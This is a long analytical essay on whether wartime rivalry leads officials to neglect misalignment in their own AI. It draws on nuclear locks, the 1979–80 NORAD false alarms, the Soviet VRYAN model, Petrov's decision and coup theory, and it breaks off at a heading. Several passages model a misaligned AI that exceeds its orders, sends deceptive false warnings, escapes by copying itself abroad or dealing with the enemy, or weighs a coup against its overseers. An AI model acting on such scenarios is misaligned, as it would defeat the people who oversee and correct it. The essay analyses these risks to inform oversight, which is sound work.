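International relations theorists have often paid little attention to what a state doesn't know about itself. In an early draft of *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) notes that they usually say states know their own capabilities perfectly but have no incentive to reveal them honestly to others. He asks what happens when a state has imperfect information about itself.

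Jervis describes two cases in which officials trusted their own agents or weapons too much. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Leaders tended to assume that their own agents were "obeying instructions" and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each government grew more suspicious of the other. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both wanted to limit which targets they bombed. The attempt failed partly because neither side could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither understood the damage it was doing.

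An AI that exceeded its orders could cause a similar misunderstanding. If officials assumed it had obeyed, they would see the enemy's retaliation as unprovoked aggression. The two cases show how misplaced trust in one's own side can contribute to a spiral. They are much weaker evidence that a spiral creates such trust, since the leaders may have been just as trusting before the dispute began. Samoa was also far from both capitals, which made it hard to find out what the agents were doing.

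### What else the argument needs

To conclude from the spiral model that officials would neglect misalignment in their own AI, one must also assume that their attention is limited, that they explain failures in a biased way, and that they trust a machine because it belongs to their own side.

There is good evidence that people's existing concerns direct their attention. According to Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention thesis", individual biases and the interests and practices of organisations affect how officials judge an adversary's intentions. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. In another, researchers asked executives from different departments to analyse the same company and consider what would be best for it as a whole, but their answers strongly reflected their own departments.

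A warning sent to Pearl Harbor in November 1941 was similarly misread. Washington told General Short, the army commander there, to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that.

These examples suggest that people notice what their work has prepared them to notice. They do not show that watching an enemy leaves less attention for one's own equipment. Short paid close attention to the security of his own base, though he had the wrong threat in mind. If executives notice the problems of their own departments, engineers whose job is to look for misalignment should be more likely to notice it, but the government would have to keep them in that job during a war and listen to them.

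The assumption about biased explanations has the strongest support. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, many experiments have found that people attribute too much of others' behaviour to character and too little to circumstances. They tend to explain their own behaviour by circumstances, partly because they know more about their own situation. They also take credit for their successes and blame failures on factors beyond their control. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that people think others are more prone to bias than they are themselves.

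The Center applies this to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It suggests that Soviet leaders would have seen the invasion as a response to the situation in the region, while outside observers would have attributed it to an aggressive and expansionist regime. The Center acknowledges that it infers this from psychological research and has no direct evidence of what either side thought.

The effect of this bias on judgments of an AI would depend on whether officials regard the system as one of their own. Calling an AI misaligned means explaining its behaviour by something like its character. Officials who see the system as part of their own side might prefer to blame circumstances, such as bad data or enemy provocation. If they see it as an outsider, the same bias could make them too quick to suspect its aims.

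Familiarity may also affect whom people suspect. When Soviet and Chinese forces clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists argued that the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists tended to blame the Soviets. Both groups worked for the United States, but each had come to see events from the point of view of the country it studied. People who use an AI every day might similarly start making excuses for it.

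The enemy-image experiments only indirectly support the assumption about trust. Burn and Oskamp found that Americans favoured their own country, but someone who approves of American foreign policy does not necessarily trust American computers. Researchers have since studied the separate question of whether an outside threat makes people trust members of their own group more.

Jervis's work on centralisation suggests the opposite. Officials who see their own government as muddled and the enemy's as disciplined should find it easier to believe in a blunder or a disobedient subordinate at home than abroad. They might accept that their own AI had malfunctioned but still insist that the enemy's AI had followed orders.

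### When the enemy really is hostile

Deterrence theorists would reply that suspecting the enemy is sometimes justified, because some enemies really are hostile and a state that fails to suspect them may invite an attack. Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, summarises their central argument as a warning that great dangers arise if an aggressor thinks its opponents lack strength or resolve.

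According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, the deterrence and spiral models both attribute wars to misperception, but of opposite kinds. In the spiral model, officials threaten a frightened rival, hoping it will back down, but the threats make it more hostile. In the deterrence model, they make concessions to an aggressor, hoping to satisfy it, but the concessions encourage it to demand more.

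Jervis thought in 1968 that the two camps disagreed mainly about the Soviet Union. He complained that the spiral theorists gave little or no evidence for their assumption that Soviet leaders were basically content with the status quo and behaved aggressively out of fear. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, published in 1982 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, objected to such thinking from the other side of the debate. As new arms talks began, it urged American diplomats to understand the Soviet Union's nature better and to stop treating it as a mirror image of the United States.

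People can also be right about an enemy without being open-minded. Jervis observes that Winston Churchill did not consider each Nazi action impartially to see whether the appeasers might have a better explanation. Churchill's suspicions were correct, but before the First World War the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office had overestimated how aggressive Germany was. We cannot judge from the strength of officials' suspicions whether they are justified.

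Suspecting an enemy can be sensible even if the suspicion is probably mistaken. Suppose there is a one in five chance that Southland plans to attack Northland. Northland would lose 10 units through needless suspicion, in unnecessary weapons and missed trade, and 100 through misplaced trust. The expected loss is 8 from needless suspicion (four-fifths of 10) and 20 from misplaced trust (one-fifth of 100). Jervis argues, without using figures, that officials have to consider how much harm each error would do as well as how likely it is.

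The same reasoning applies to their own AI. Suppose a system has a one in 20 chance of being misaligned, using a misaligned one would cause a loss of 500 units, and a reliable check would use up 10. The expected loss from skipping the check is 25 units, more than the check would use, so officials should carry it out. Southland's hostility is no reason to skip it unless the people who would do the checking are urgently needed elsewhere.

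Officials would also need evidence that distinguished between the dangers they might be facing. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But the ships would at first have followed the same course to invade Norway, which they did. Jervis thinks the officials' interpretation was not foolish, but that they should have been less confident in it.

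If an AI did something harmful during an enemy cyberattack, officials could make the same mistake by treating the timing as proof of tampering. They would learn more by testing a copy that the enemy could not have reached. If the copy did the same thing, they would have good reason to look for a cause in the AI's design or training.

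## Nuclear weapons and warning computers, 1960 to 1983

American officers ran a rough version of this test in June 1980, after their warning system reported Soviet missiles that did not exist. They set the system up as it had been on the night of the false alarm and waited to see whether the error would return, which it did three days after the alarm. The strongest cases of officials doubting their own side in a rivalry involve nuclear weapons, because those officials wrote down what they feared and spent money to prevent it.

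### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the central difficulty of controlling the American arsenal as the always/never problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft or disobedience. Many precautions against unwanted use also make the weapon harder to use on purpose.

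Suppose an officer who can launch a missile alone has a one in 20 chance of failing to act on a real order and a one in 1,000 chance of launching without one. If two such officers must act together, and they decide independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million. But either officer can now block a proper launch, so the chance of failing to fire when ordered rises from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A commander who expects a surprise attack may think the added safety is not worth that risk. Rivalry can therefore make officials less willing to restrain their own weapons while also giving them more weapons to worry about.

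### Locks on the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with the forces of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), its alliance with Canada and much of western Europe. Some of these weapons, in the custody of American officers, were for allied aircraft that stood ready to take off at short notice.

A State Department memorandum records that late that year Representative Chet Holifield and four fellow members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The committee came to doubt whether the United States still had legal possession of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers, according to a commentary reposted by OpEdNews. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge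 Bundy, stopped sending out more weapons until plans for locks were under way.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were unenthusiastic. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given what the forces there had to be ready to do.

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listing four things that a lock might achieve:

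- It could stop a single psychotic person from using a weapon.
- It could satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control.
- It could prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
- It could make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner arranged these four aims by technical difficulty, not by importance. Allies were probably the main worry. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) calls them the original motivation for the locks, although his list of people to keep out also includes enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops. All four of Wiesner's aims reflect a fear of people who might use the weapon without permission, rather than of the weapon itself.

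The locks became known as permissive action links. The main type was an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with one, so they would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket. Wiesner considered the worry that hastily made hardware would make the weapons less reliable, and reported general agreement that such simple devices would not reduce reliability.

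His reply to the fear of delay was less satisfactory. He pointed out that commanders at any level could hold the combination, and that in an emergency a headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field. This would make the weapons as ready as they were without locks, but control over them would be no better than before, since a lock does little to restrain someone who has the combination.

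Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options. It covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American units, at a cost of about $23 million. The cheapest option would have cost about $3 million and covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks the highest national priority in March of that year.

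By every outward sign, this was inward suspicion. No ally had seized a bomb, yet officials examined their own side's arrangements, changed the weapons and held back further deliveries until they had a remedy. A lock is also useful against dangers its designers never considered. If a computer could prepare a weapon for firing but only a human headquarters had the unlocking number, the lock would restrain the computer too, provided the computer could not obtain the number.

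### The argument over eight zeros

Minuteman missiles were in silos in the United States, so no ally could seize one. In August 1963 the Defense Department put off any decision about locks for them until it had a report on feasibility (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Accounts differ on what happened afterwards.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlocking code to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The Pentagon told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) replied with pages from the missile's technical manual. The 1973 version required crews to keep the eight code switches at zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for changing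 them. A crew member unlocked the missiles by turning a different switch.

Launch crews had everything they needed to fire as long as the enabling code was kept in their launch centres, whatever its digits were. The Air Force might answer that a switch left at its usual setting is not really a code, but that hardly matters for the question of control. Blair also quotes the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command in charge of bombers and land-based missiles. It describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and having higher authority send it with the order to fire.

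SAC improved the safeguard to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, and proposed letting one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That would break the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, so SAC needed a technical substitute.

Missile crews and security teams also took precautions against their own missiles. According to a 1962 checklist that Blair quotes, one alarm meant that about half the conditions for launch were already met, and one more error or malfunction might start the countdown. The crew could prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. Blair adds that security teams sometimes parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened. Blair was accusing the Air Force of misleading Congress, but the checklist dates from the time and shows that engineers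 thought the countdown might start without an order. They were concerned about a malfunction, however, and not about a missile with aims of its own.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watched for missiles from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe the warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile in flight. Because the two methods relied on different physical effects, officers could use one to check the other. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and a reserve command post.

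The officers were used to false alarms. They held 78 conferences in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980, about two a week, to discuss signals that might have been a threat to North America. None of the signals turned out to be an attack.

On 9 November 1979, warning computers showed a mass attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but satellite data did not confirm any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes. Data from an exercise had got into the live system. It was harder to explain how the data had reached the warning centres, and NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be reproduced (UPI, 2019). The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the danger.

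Another false alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller meanwhile sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, and the Pentagon's display began to show missiles from submarines. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific before the alert ended. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website, reconstructs these events and notes that accounts differ in some details.

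Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers on the displays did not develop as they would in a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

SAC could prepare for an attack by starting the bombers' engines while it doubted the computer and investigated its own system. Starting the engines had few drawbacks, and the crews could stop at any time. If the warning was true, bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape.

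NORAD then looked for the fault by repeating the conditions of 3 June, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false missile warnings returned. The test used the live system, so SAC's crews had to start their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer. Engineers traced the error to a chip in a device that formatted outgoing messages. NORAD constantly checked its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could not see that they were reporting an attack.

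One team of investigators checked more than 3,000 wires, and four laboratories or companies concluded that tarnish on the chip's pins was not to blame. The senators' published list of these studies includes no search for Soviet sabotage. A classified version of their report might mention one, but according to the public record, officials suspected their own equipment almost immediately and kept investigating it until they found a broken part.

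The error was easier to recognize because the chip produced nonsense that differed from one command post to the next. A deceptive, misaligned AI might send every command post the same plausible false report. Only the check against independent sensors would then still work, provided the AI did not control those too.

### What Congress and the auditors wanted

NORAD changed its line-check messages so they no longer resembled warnings, added software to verify outgoing messages, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions they would now compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

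Hart and Goldwater thought that the human part of the system had worked and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They were more worried about management, which the Air Force had divided among four commands. They wanted one commander to control the system's resources, but wanted the people who judged whether an attack was happening to stay separate from those who would respond to it. Too much suspicion of one's own warning system can also be dangerous, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy hunting for a computer error would recognise a real attack if one followed.

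*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, found no link between slow computer-purchasing rules and the false alarms. It attributed the alarms to bad procedures and too few software checks. The senators blamed the purchasing rules for obsolete equipment and wanted NORAD exempted from them. GAO instead blamed the system's wider problems on fragmented management and an order to use standard military computers that were not good enough for NORAD's work. It wanted that order lifted.

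The auditors had criticised the same computers in 1978, before the alarms, for delays and inadequate capacity. They had not predicted the false warnings, but they had given the government reasons to examine the system, and the alarms made it act faster. After the accident of 1979, NORAD got a separate $16 million facility for testing software. Hart and Goldwater say that approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months were completed in less than two months.

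### RYAN and the computer that measured danger

In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The collection programme was known as RYAN. CIA (1997) concludes that the alert probably reflected genuine fear and was not simply propaganda.

Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, looked for preparations abroad, while a special KGB unit managed a computer model called VRYAN. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret American review declassified in 2015, the model was supposed to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of strength between the two sides. It was also supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that attacking first might be justified. The model therefore estimated how dangerous the situation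 had become, rather than detecting missiles in flight.

According to the review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped ...*, the database contained more than 40,000 weighted elements, and the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare. A made-up index with three elements shows how weights affect the result. Suppose the United States scores 100 on everything, while the Soviet Union scores 90 for missiles, 50 for industry and 60 for allies. If missiles count for half the total, industry for three-tenths and allies for a fifth, the Soviet score is 72. If the analysts swap the weights for missiles and industry, it drops to 64, although nothing in the world has changed. Analysts who already thought their country was falling behind might choose the weights that agreed with them.

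The result would still look scientific. An article described by the National Security Archive claimed that a computerised Soviet method of measuring the correlation of forces gave "highly objective, empirically provable" results. This may not have been the method behind VRYAN. But if Soviet officials thought of VRYAN in the same way, they would have expected the computer to correct biased judgement, when it might only have made the bias harder to notice.

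RYAN was a large-scale case of suspicion directed at the enemy. The KGB put its forces to work looking for an American plan and collecting information about American preparations. The advisory board's summary does not mention any Soviet attempt to check the model's accuracy or to stop using it, but American intelligence knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions and could easily have missed one. The National Security Archive also acknowledges that some historians think writers on the war scare have relied too much on the same scanty evidence.

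A mistake by VRYAN would have been hard to detect. When NORAD's computers showed missiles, officers could check with the radar stations, and within half an hour everyone would know whether the warning was real. There was no comparable check on a VRYAN report that the balance of forces was dangerously bad. Even years of peace would not have proved it wrong, since the Americans might have been waiting for a better moment.

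The Americans made a different mistake. In their 1984 estimates, intelligence analysts dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, and Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an attack he knew to be preposterous. The spiral model centres on this error about motives. The board mainly criticised the analysts for not considering how much worse it would be to dismiss a real fear than to take a false one seriously.

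### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow. Its computers analysed satellite data for launches from American missile fields, to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide what to do (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The system reported a missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

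His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the Americans would have started a war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system. Radar showed nothing unusual, but it would not have picked up missiles until some minutes later, so the lack of an early radar detection was only weak evidence against an attack.

Petrov's beliefs about the enemy made him suspicious of his own computer. He thought the Americans were too competent to start a war with only five missiles. His reasoning was sensible, but it worked only if a false alarm looked different from the attack he expected. In 1979, NORAD's computers had shown a mass raid, which is what Petrov would have expected in a real war. An officer there who reasoned as he did would have had to believe the alarm until the satellite data came in.

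He was also unusually well placed to distrust the system. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) recounts that he had worked on its software and knew that his superiors had put it into service "raw". In a Russian interview quoted there, he says that he had studied all the programs and knew them much better than the computer did, and that a computer can never be cleverer than the person who created it. Few people who use a large AI model could claim to know it that well, and its developers might not be sure that it could never be cleverer than they are.

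Even so, Petrov had doubts. He recalled thinking that somebody might really have launched a strike, which made it harder to pick up the telephone. We know his reasons mainly from what he said years later, when he knew he had been right. The suspicion of his own side's warning system was also one man's rather than his government's, and in the same year Soviet intelligence was searching the West for signs of an attack.

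### Why officials checked their own side

The rivalry cannot explain the pattern by itself, because it was present in every case. Washington fitted locks to the weapons in Europe but let Minuteman crews keep the means of launching their missiles. If Blair is right about the Air Force's motives, it left those missiles easy to fire because it feared the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union felt at least as threatened as the United States, and it responded by creating RYAN.

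The harm a mistake could do is a better explanation, though it is still incomplete. It helps explain why Kennedy acted before anything had gone wrong, and why NORAD had more than one kind of sensor. But a Minuteman launched without orders would have been just as disastrous as a stolen bomb, and only a plan to reduce staff led officials to put the code out of the crews' reach. The risk of disaster gives officials a good reason to look for faults, but they may not look until something makes them.

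In Europe, doubts about the weapons came from Holifield's committee, outsiders who inspected them but did not have to fight a war with them. The commanders who relied on the weapons thought them safe enough. At NORAD, a visible failure raised doubts about the warning computers, after auditors had been complaining for some time. Outside inspection and visible failure are both less likely to have raised doubts about VRYAN, which a secret service ran and which could hardly fail in public. A government's own AI might be in a similar position if nobody could check its advice against events and only its users were allowed to examine it.

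The attention at NORAD did not last either. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony to Congress five years after the faulty chip, found that the system still used incompatible computers and lacked a reliable power supply. False events continued. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on modernisation, but GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

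## When an outside threat turns suspicion inward, 2001 to 2024

Few people ever inspect a warning computer or a nuclear weapon, but almost everyone has an opinion of the government and army that use them. If an outside threat makes people trust their own government and army more, they might also trust the machines those institutions use. The experiments on enemy images measured attitudes to the rival and did not test this. Polls from before and after the attacks on the United States in 2001 and Ukraine in 2022 offer some evidence, as do research on coups and two cases of sabotage.

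### Trust at home after an attack

American pollsters have asked since 1958 how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a Pew Research Center compilation, gives the share who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". In polls for CBS and the *New York Times*, that share rose from 31 per cent in January 2001 to 55 per cent in late October, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It then fell to 48 per cent in December, 46 per cent in January 2002 and 38 per cent in July, losing more than two-thirds of the earlier gain.

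Trust rose from 38 to 70 per cent among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, and from 26 to 47 per cent among Democrats. But it varied by issue. Government Executive's *Americans trust government on national security, not social issues* (2002) describes an ABC News poll from January 2002 that asked each half of its sample a different question. In one half, 68 per cent usually trusted Washington on national security and terrorism, while in the other only 38 per cent usually trusted it on matters such as health care and education. We can't tell how much of that gap the attacks caused without answers to the same two questions from before September 2001.

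War does not always raise trust. According to Bell, it fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 53 per cent in 1972, a decline he dates to the escalation of the Vietnam War. The response to terrorism also varies. Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, combined about 325 studies and found a small but significant association between terrorism and both hostility to outsiders and support for leaders. Studies conducted in the United States or Israel found stronger effects. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2023), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, examined attacks that occurred during European Social Survey interviews in five countries. Trust in institutions rose after some attacks, including one in France in 2015, but stayed the same or fell after others, such as one in Russia in 2012. Overall, there was no significant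 effect. The American response of 2001 is therefore a poor guide to responses elsewhere.

Ukraine faced a much greater threat. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians which institutions they trusted in December 2021, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, and again in later Decembers. Euromaidan Press (2023) reports the results for 2021 and 2022, and the Ukrainian media organisation IMI reports those for 2023.

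| Institution | Trust, Dec 2021 | Trust, Dec 2022 | Trust, Dec 2023 | Share of the gain lost by Dec 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 14% | 52% | 26% | 68% |
| Parliament | 11% | 35% | 15% | 83% |
| President | 27% | 84% | 62% | 39% |
| Police | 30% | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Security Service | 29% | 63% | 58% | 15% |

Trust lasted best in the institutions that dealt most directly with the enemy. The Security Service, which hunts spies and saboteurs, kept most of its gain, and Yagunov (2025) reports that 54 per cent still trusted it in December 2024. Trust in the armed forces was 96 per cent in both 2022 and 2023 and 92 per cent in 2024. Gallup, using a different question, found a similar divergence. *War Rally Fades for Ukraine's Leadership* (Zapryanova and Vigers, 2024) reports that confidence in the national government fell from 60 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2024, while the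 military kept almost universal support.

These results give some support to the argument that suspicion is directed outward, since a military AI would belong to the institutions that people keep trusting during a war. But the pollsters asked the public about institutions, while the officials who decide whether to examine an AI know far more about its record. People may also trust a security service because it is looking for traitors, so trust in it can coexist with a great deal of inward suspicion.

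Ukrainians also remained suspicious of corruption on their own side. After three years of full-scale war, 85 per cent said in Gallup's *4 Charts Show Ukrainians' Shifting Views of Their Leadership* (2025) that corruption was widespread in their government, almost the same as the average of 84 per cent from 2007 to 2024. People may therefore keep watching for a fault at home during a war if they were already familiar with it in peacetime. Ukrainians had long been familiar with corruption, but few officials anywhere have had much experience of AI misalignment.

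### Threats from inside the group

An outside threat may unite people only as long as they think it comes from outside. Greenaway and Cruwys (2018), in *The source model of group threat*, argue that a threat from another group, such as an enemy army, tends to strengthen the ties between a group's members, while a threat from some of the members tends to weaken them.

Infectious disease is an example of the second kind. An article in Social Science Space points out that people often catch a virus from friends and relatives, who may have no symptoms. Messages that tell people to assume those around them are infected can therefore undermine trust within the group. The article cites a study of Ebola by Greenaway and Cruwys as evidence.

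A misaligned AI is more like an infected friend than a spy, since an infected friend is dangerous without being disloyal. Health officials can ask people to take a test without accusing them of treason, and a government could test its AI in the same spirit. But it would first have to accept that the danger might come from inside. According to the abstract of *The Intergroup and Intragroup Dynamics of Group Threat*, a later review, members of a group appraise threats collectively, partly through discussion, so an official's view of where a danger comes from may depend on who else is in the meeting.

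Wartime governments often prefer to explain danger as the work of insiders acting for the enemy. Such insiders are called a fifth column, a term from the Spanish Civil War, when Nationalist forces advancing on Madrid in four columns claimed to have a fifth among the city's residents. In their 2022 book *Enemies Within*, the political scientists Harris Mylonas and Scott Radnitz use the term for domestic actors who work with a state's foreign rivals to undermine it. Some fifth columns have been real, such as Hitler's sympathisers in several countries, but governments have also accused innocent people.

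After the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. General John DeWitt, who recommended the removal, argued that the lack of any sabotage so far was a sign that sabotage was coming. Four decades later, a congressional commission found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

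During the internment, officials turned suspicion inward on an enormous scale, but they chose their targets by supposed connection to the enemy. Officials searching for a fifth column among their AI systems would probably look first at models from a rival country, foreign components and engineers with relatives abroad. A system that loyal citizens had trained domestically on domestic chips would attract little attention, although its training could still have left it misaligned. DeWitt's reasoning would not help either, because if good behaviour counts as evidence of a hidden plot, no test can clear a system.

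Such accusations can also fall on people whose job is to investigate their own side. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy proposed stripping two Ukrainian anti-corruption agencies of their independence, citing Russian influence. Ukrainians protested across the country, and he soon backed down. The proposal could have done harm even if the claim was true, because infiltrated investigators may still be investigating real corruption. Anyone who publicly questioned a military AI in wartime could face a similar charge, and in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic, an American AI developer, a supply-chain risk.

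### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

Rulers have long worried about their own armies, because soldiers strong enough to defend a state are also strong enough to overthrow its ruler. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9 per cent of all changes of leader. The traditional view was that a growing foreign threat increases this danger, because the ruler has to strengthen the army to meet it.

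McMahon and Slantchev think this view leaves out the fact that an army seizing power also takes over the war. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, the country still faced the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. Plotters therefore have to consider whether they can beat both the ruler and the enemy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a strong enemy can keep a general loyal. If he stays loyal and the state survives the war, he receives 40 units. If he attempts a coup, he has a 60 per cent chance of taking over, and receives 100 units if he then beats the enemy. He gets nothing if the coup fails or the enemy wins. A coup also disrupts the defence, which reduces the state's chance of survival, especially when the enemy is strong.

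| Enemy | Chance of survival if he is loyal | Chance of survival after a successful coup | Expected value of loyalty | Expected value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 38 | 54 |
| Strong | 70% | 30% | 28 | 18 |

Against the weak enemy, loyalty is worth 38 (95 per cent of 40) and a coup is worth 54 (60 per cent of 90 per cent of 100), so the general rebels. Against the strong enemy he stays loyal, because he would probably lose power after seizing it.

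McMahon and Slantchev's own model reaches this result differently. In it, a coup does not affect the army's chance of beating the enemy, but attempting one reduces the general's payoff by a fixed amount. On the scale used above, the values behind their graphs are 25 for loyalty, 100 for personal rule and 30 for the loss from attempting a coup. Suppose the general has an 80 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler. If he also has an 80 per cent chance of beating the enemy, loyalty is worth 20 and a coup 34. If his chance against the enemy is only 40 per cent, loyalty is worth 10 and a coup 2. A stronger enemy makes seizing power less valuable, while the loss from attempting it stays the same.

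The ruler in the model can anticipate all this, so if she knows how strong the enemy is, she gives the army only as much as she safely can, and no coup occurs. Against a very strong enemy, she can give it everything it needs. McMahon and Slantchev cite Saddam Hussein, who relaxed his restrictions on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran because it was fighting for the survival of the state. They contrast him with Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who faced only moderate threats for most of his rule and kept his army weak.

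Coups become possible again when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. In the simplified example, suppose the ruler believes the enemy is strong and builds a large army, but the general's intelligence officers discover that the enemy is weak. The general now has the means to rebel and no reason to hold back. The ruler could protect herself by keeping the army small, but it might then be too weak to face a strong enemy. According to McMahon and Slantchev, the danger of a coup comes from this uncertainty about the threat, not from the threat itself.

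McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be most likely after a long peace, when opinions about possible enemies can diverge, and least likely in a long war, when everyone can see how serious the threat is. They note that a study by Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely during wars (an erratum to their article restores the citation). This finding fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital, and plotters can't be sure who would join them. Some soldiers rebel during a war anyway, as happened in Mali.

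### Would an AI need the enemy beaten?

The general stays loyal only because he needs the enemy beaten. If the same were true of AI, a government would have less reason to fear its own systems in a war than in peacetime, and could safely remove some of its controls on them. But suppose a guard in the simplified example can enjoy the whole prize even if the enemy wins. A coup is then worth 60 per cent of 100, or 60, compared with 28 for loyalty, so a strong enemy does not keep this guard loyal.

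In the strong-enemy case, the guard would rebel even if it could keep only a quarter of its gains under enemy rule. A coup is worth 18 units plus 42 per cent of whatever the guard would receive if it took over and the enemy then won. It becomes more attractive than loyalty once the guard would receive more than about 24 units in that event.

Whether an AI would be such a guard depends on its aims and on what it needs to pursue them. A defeated general may be shot, whereas an AI could conceivably carry on by copying itself to computers abroad or making a deal with the enemy. But large AI systems need data centres, electricity and people to maintain them. An enemy might bomb the data centres, or capture the system and replace it with one of its own. An AI that could not escape would have some of the general's reasons for wanting its own side to win, whatever its other aims.

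Officials would struggle to tell which situation they were in. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler knows how much the general benefits from the existing order, and can choose a general from a privileged group with more to lose. Officials know much less about what an AI stands to lose, or whether it has lasting aims. If they also relied on an AI to analyse and summarise intelligence reports, it could understand the threat better than they did, which is the condition under which coups return in the model.

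Many misaligned systems would not be planning anything like a coup. The robotic arm that only appeared to grasp objects had no such plan, and a cyber-defence system that interpreted its orders too broadly wouldn't have one either. A strong enemy can't deter such a system, because it does not know that it is doing anything its side would punish. A government that relaxed its controls on AI in wartime, as Saddam did with his army, would be relying on a kind of self-interest that the system might not have.

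### The centrifuges at Natanz

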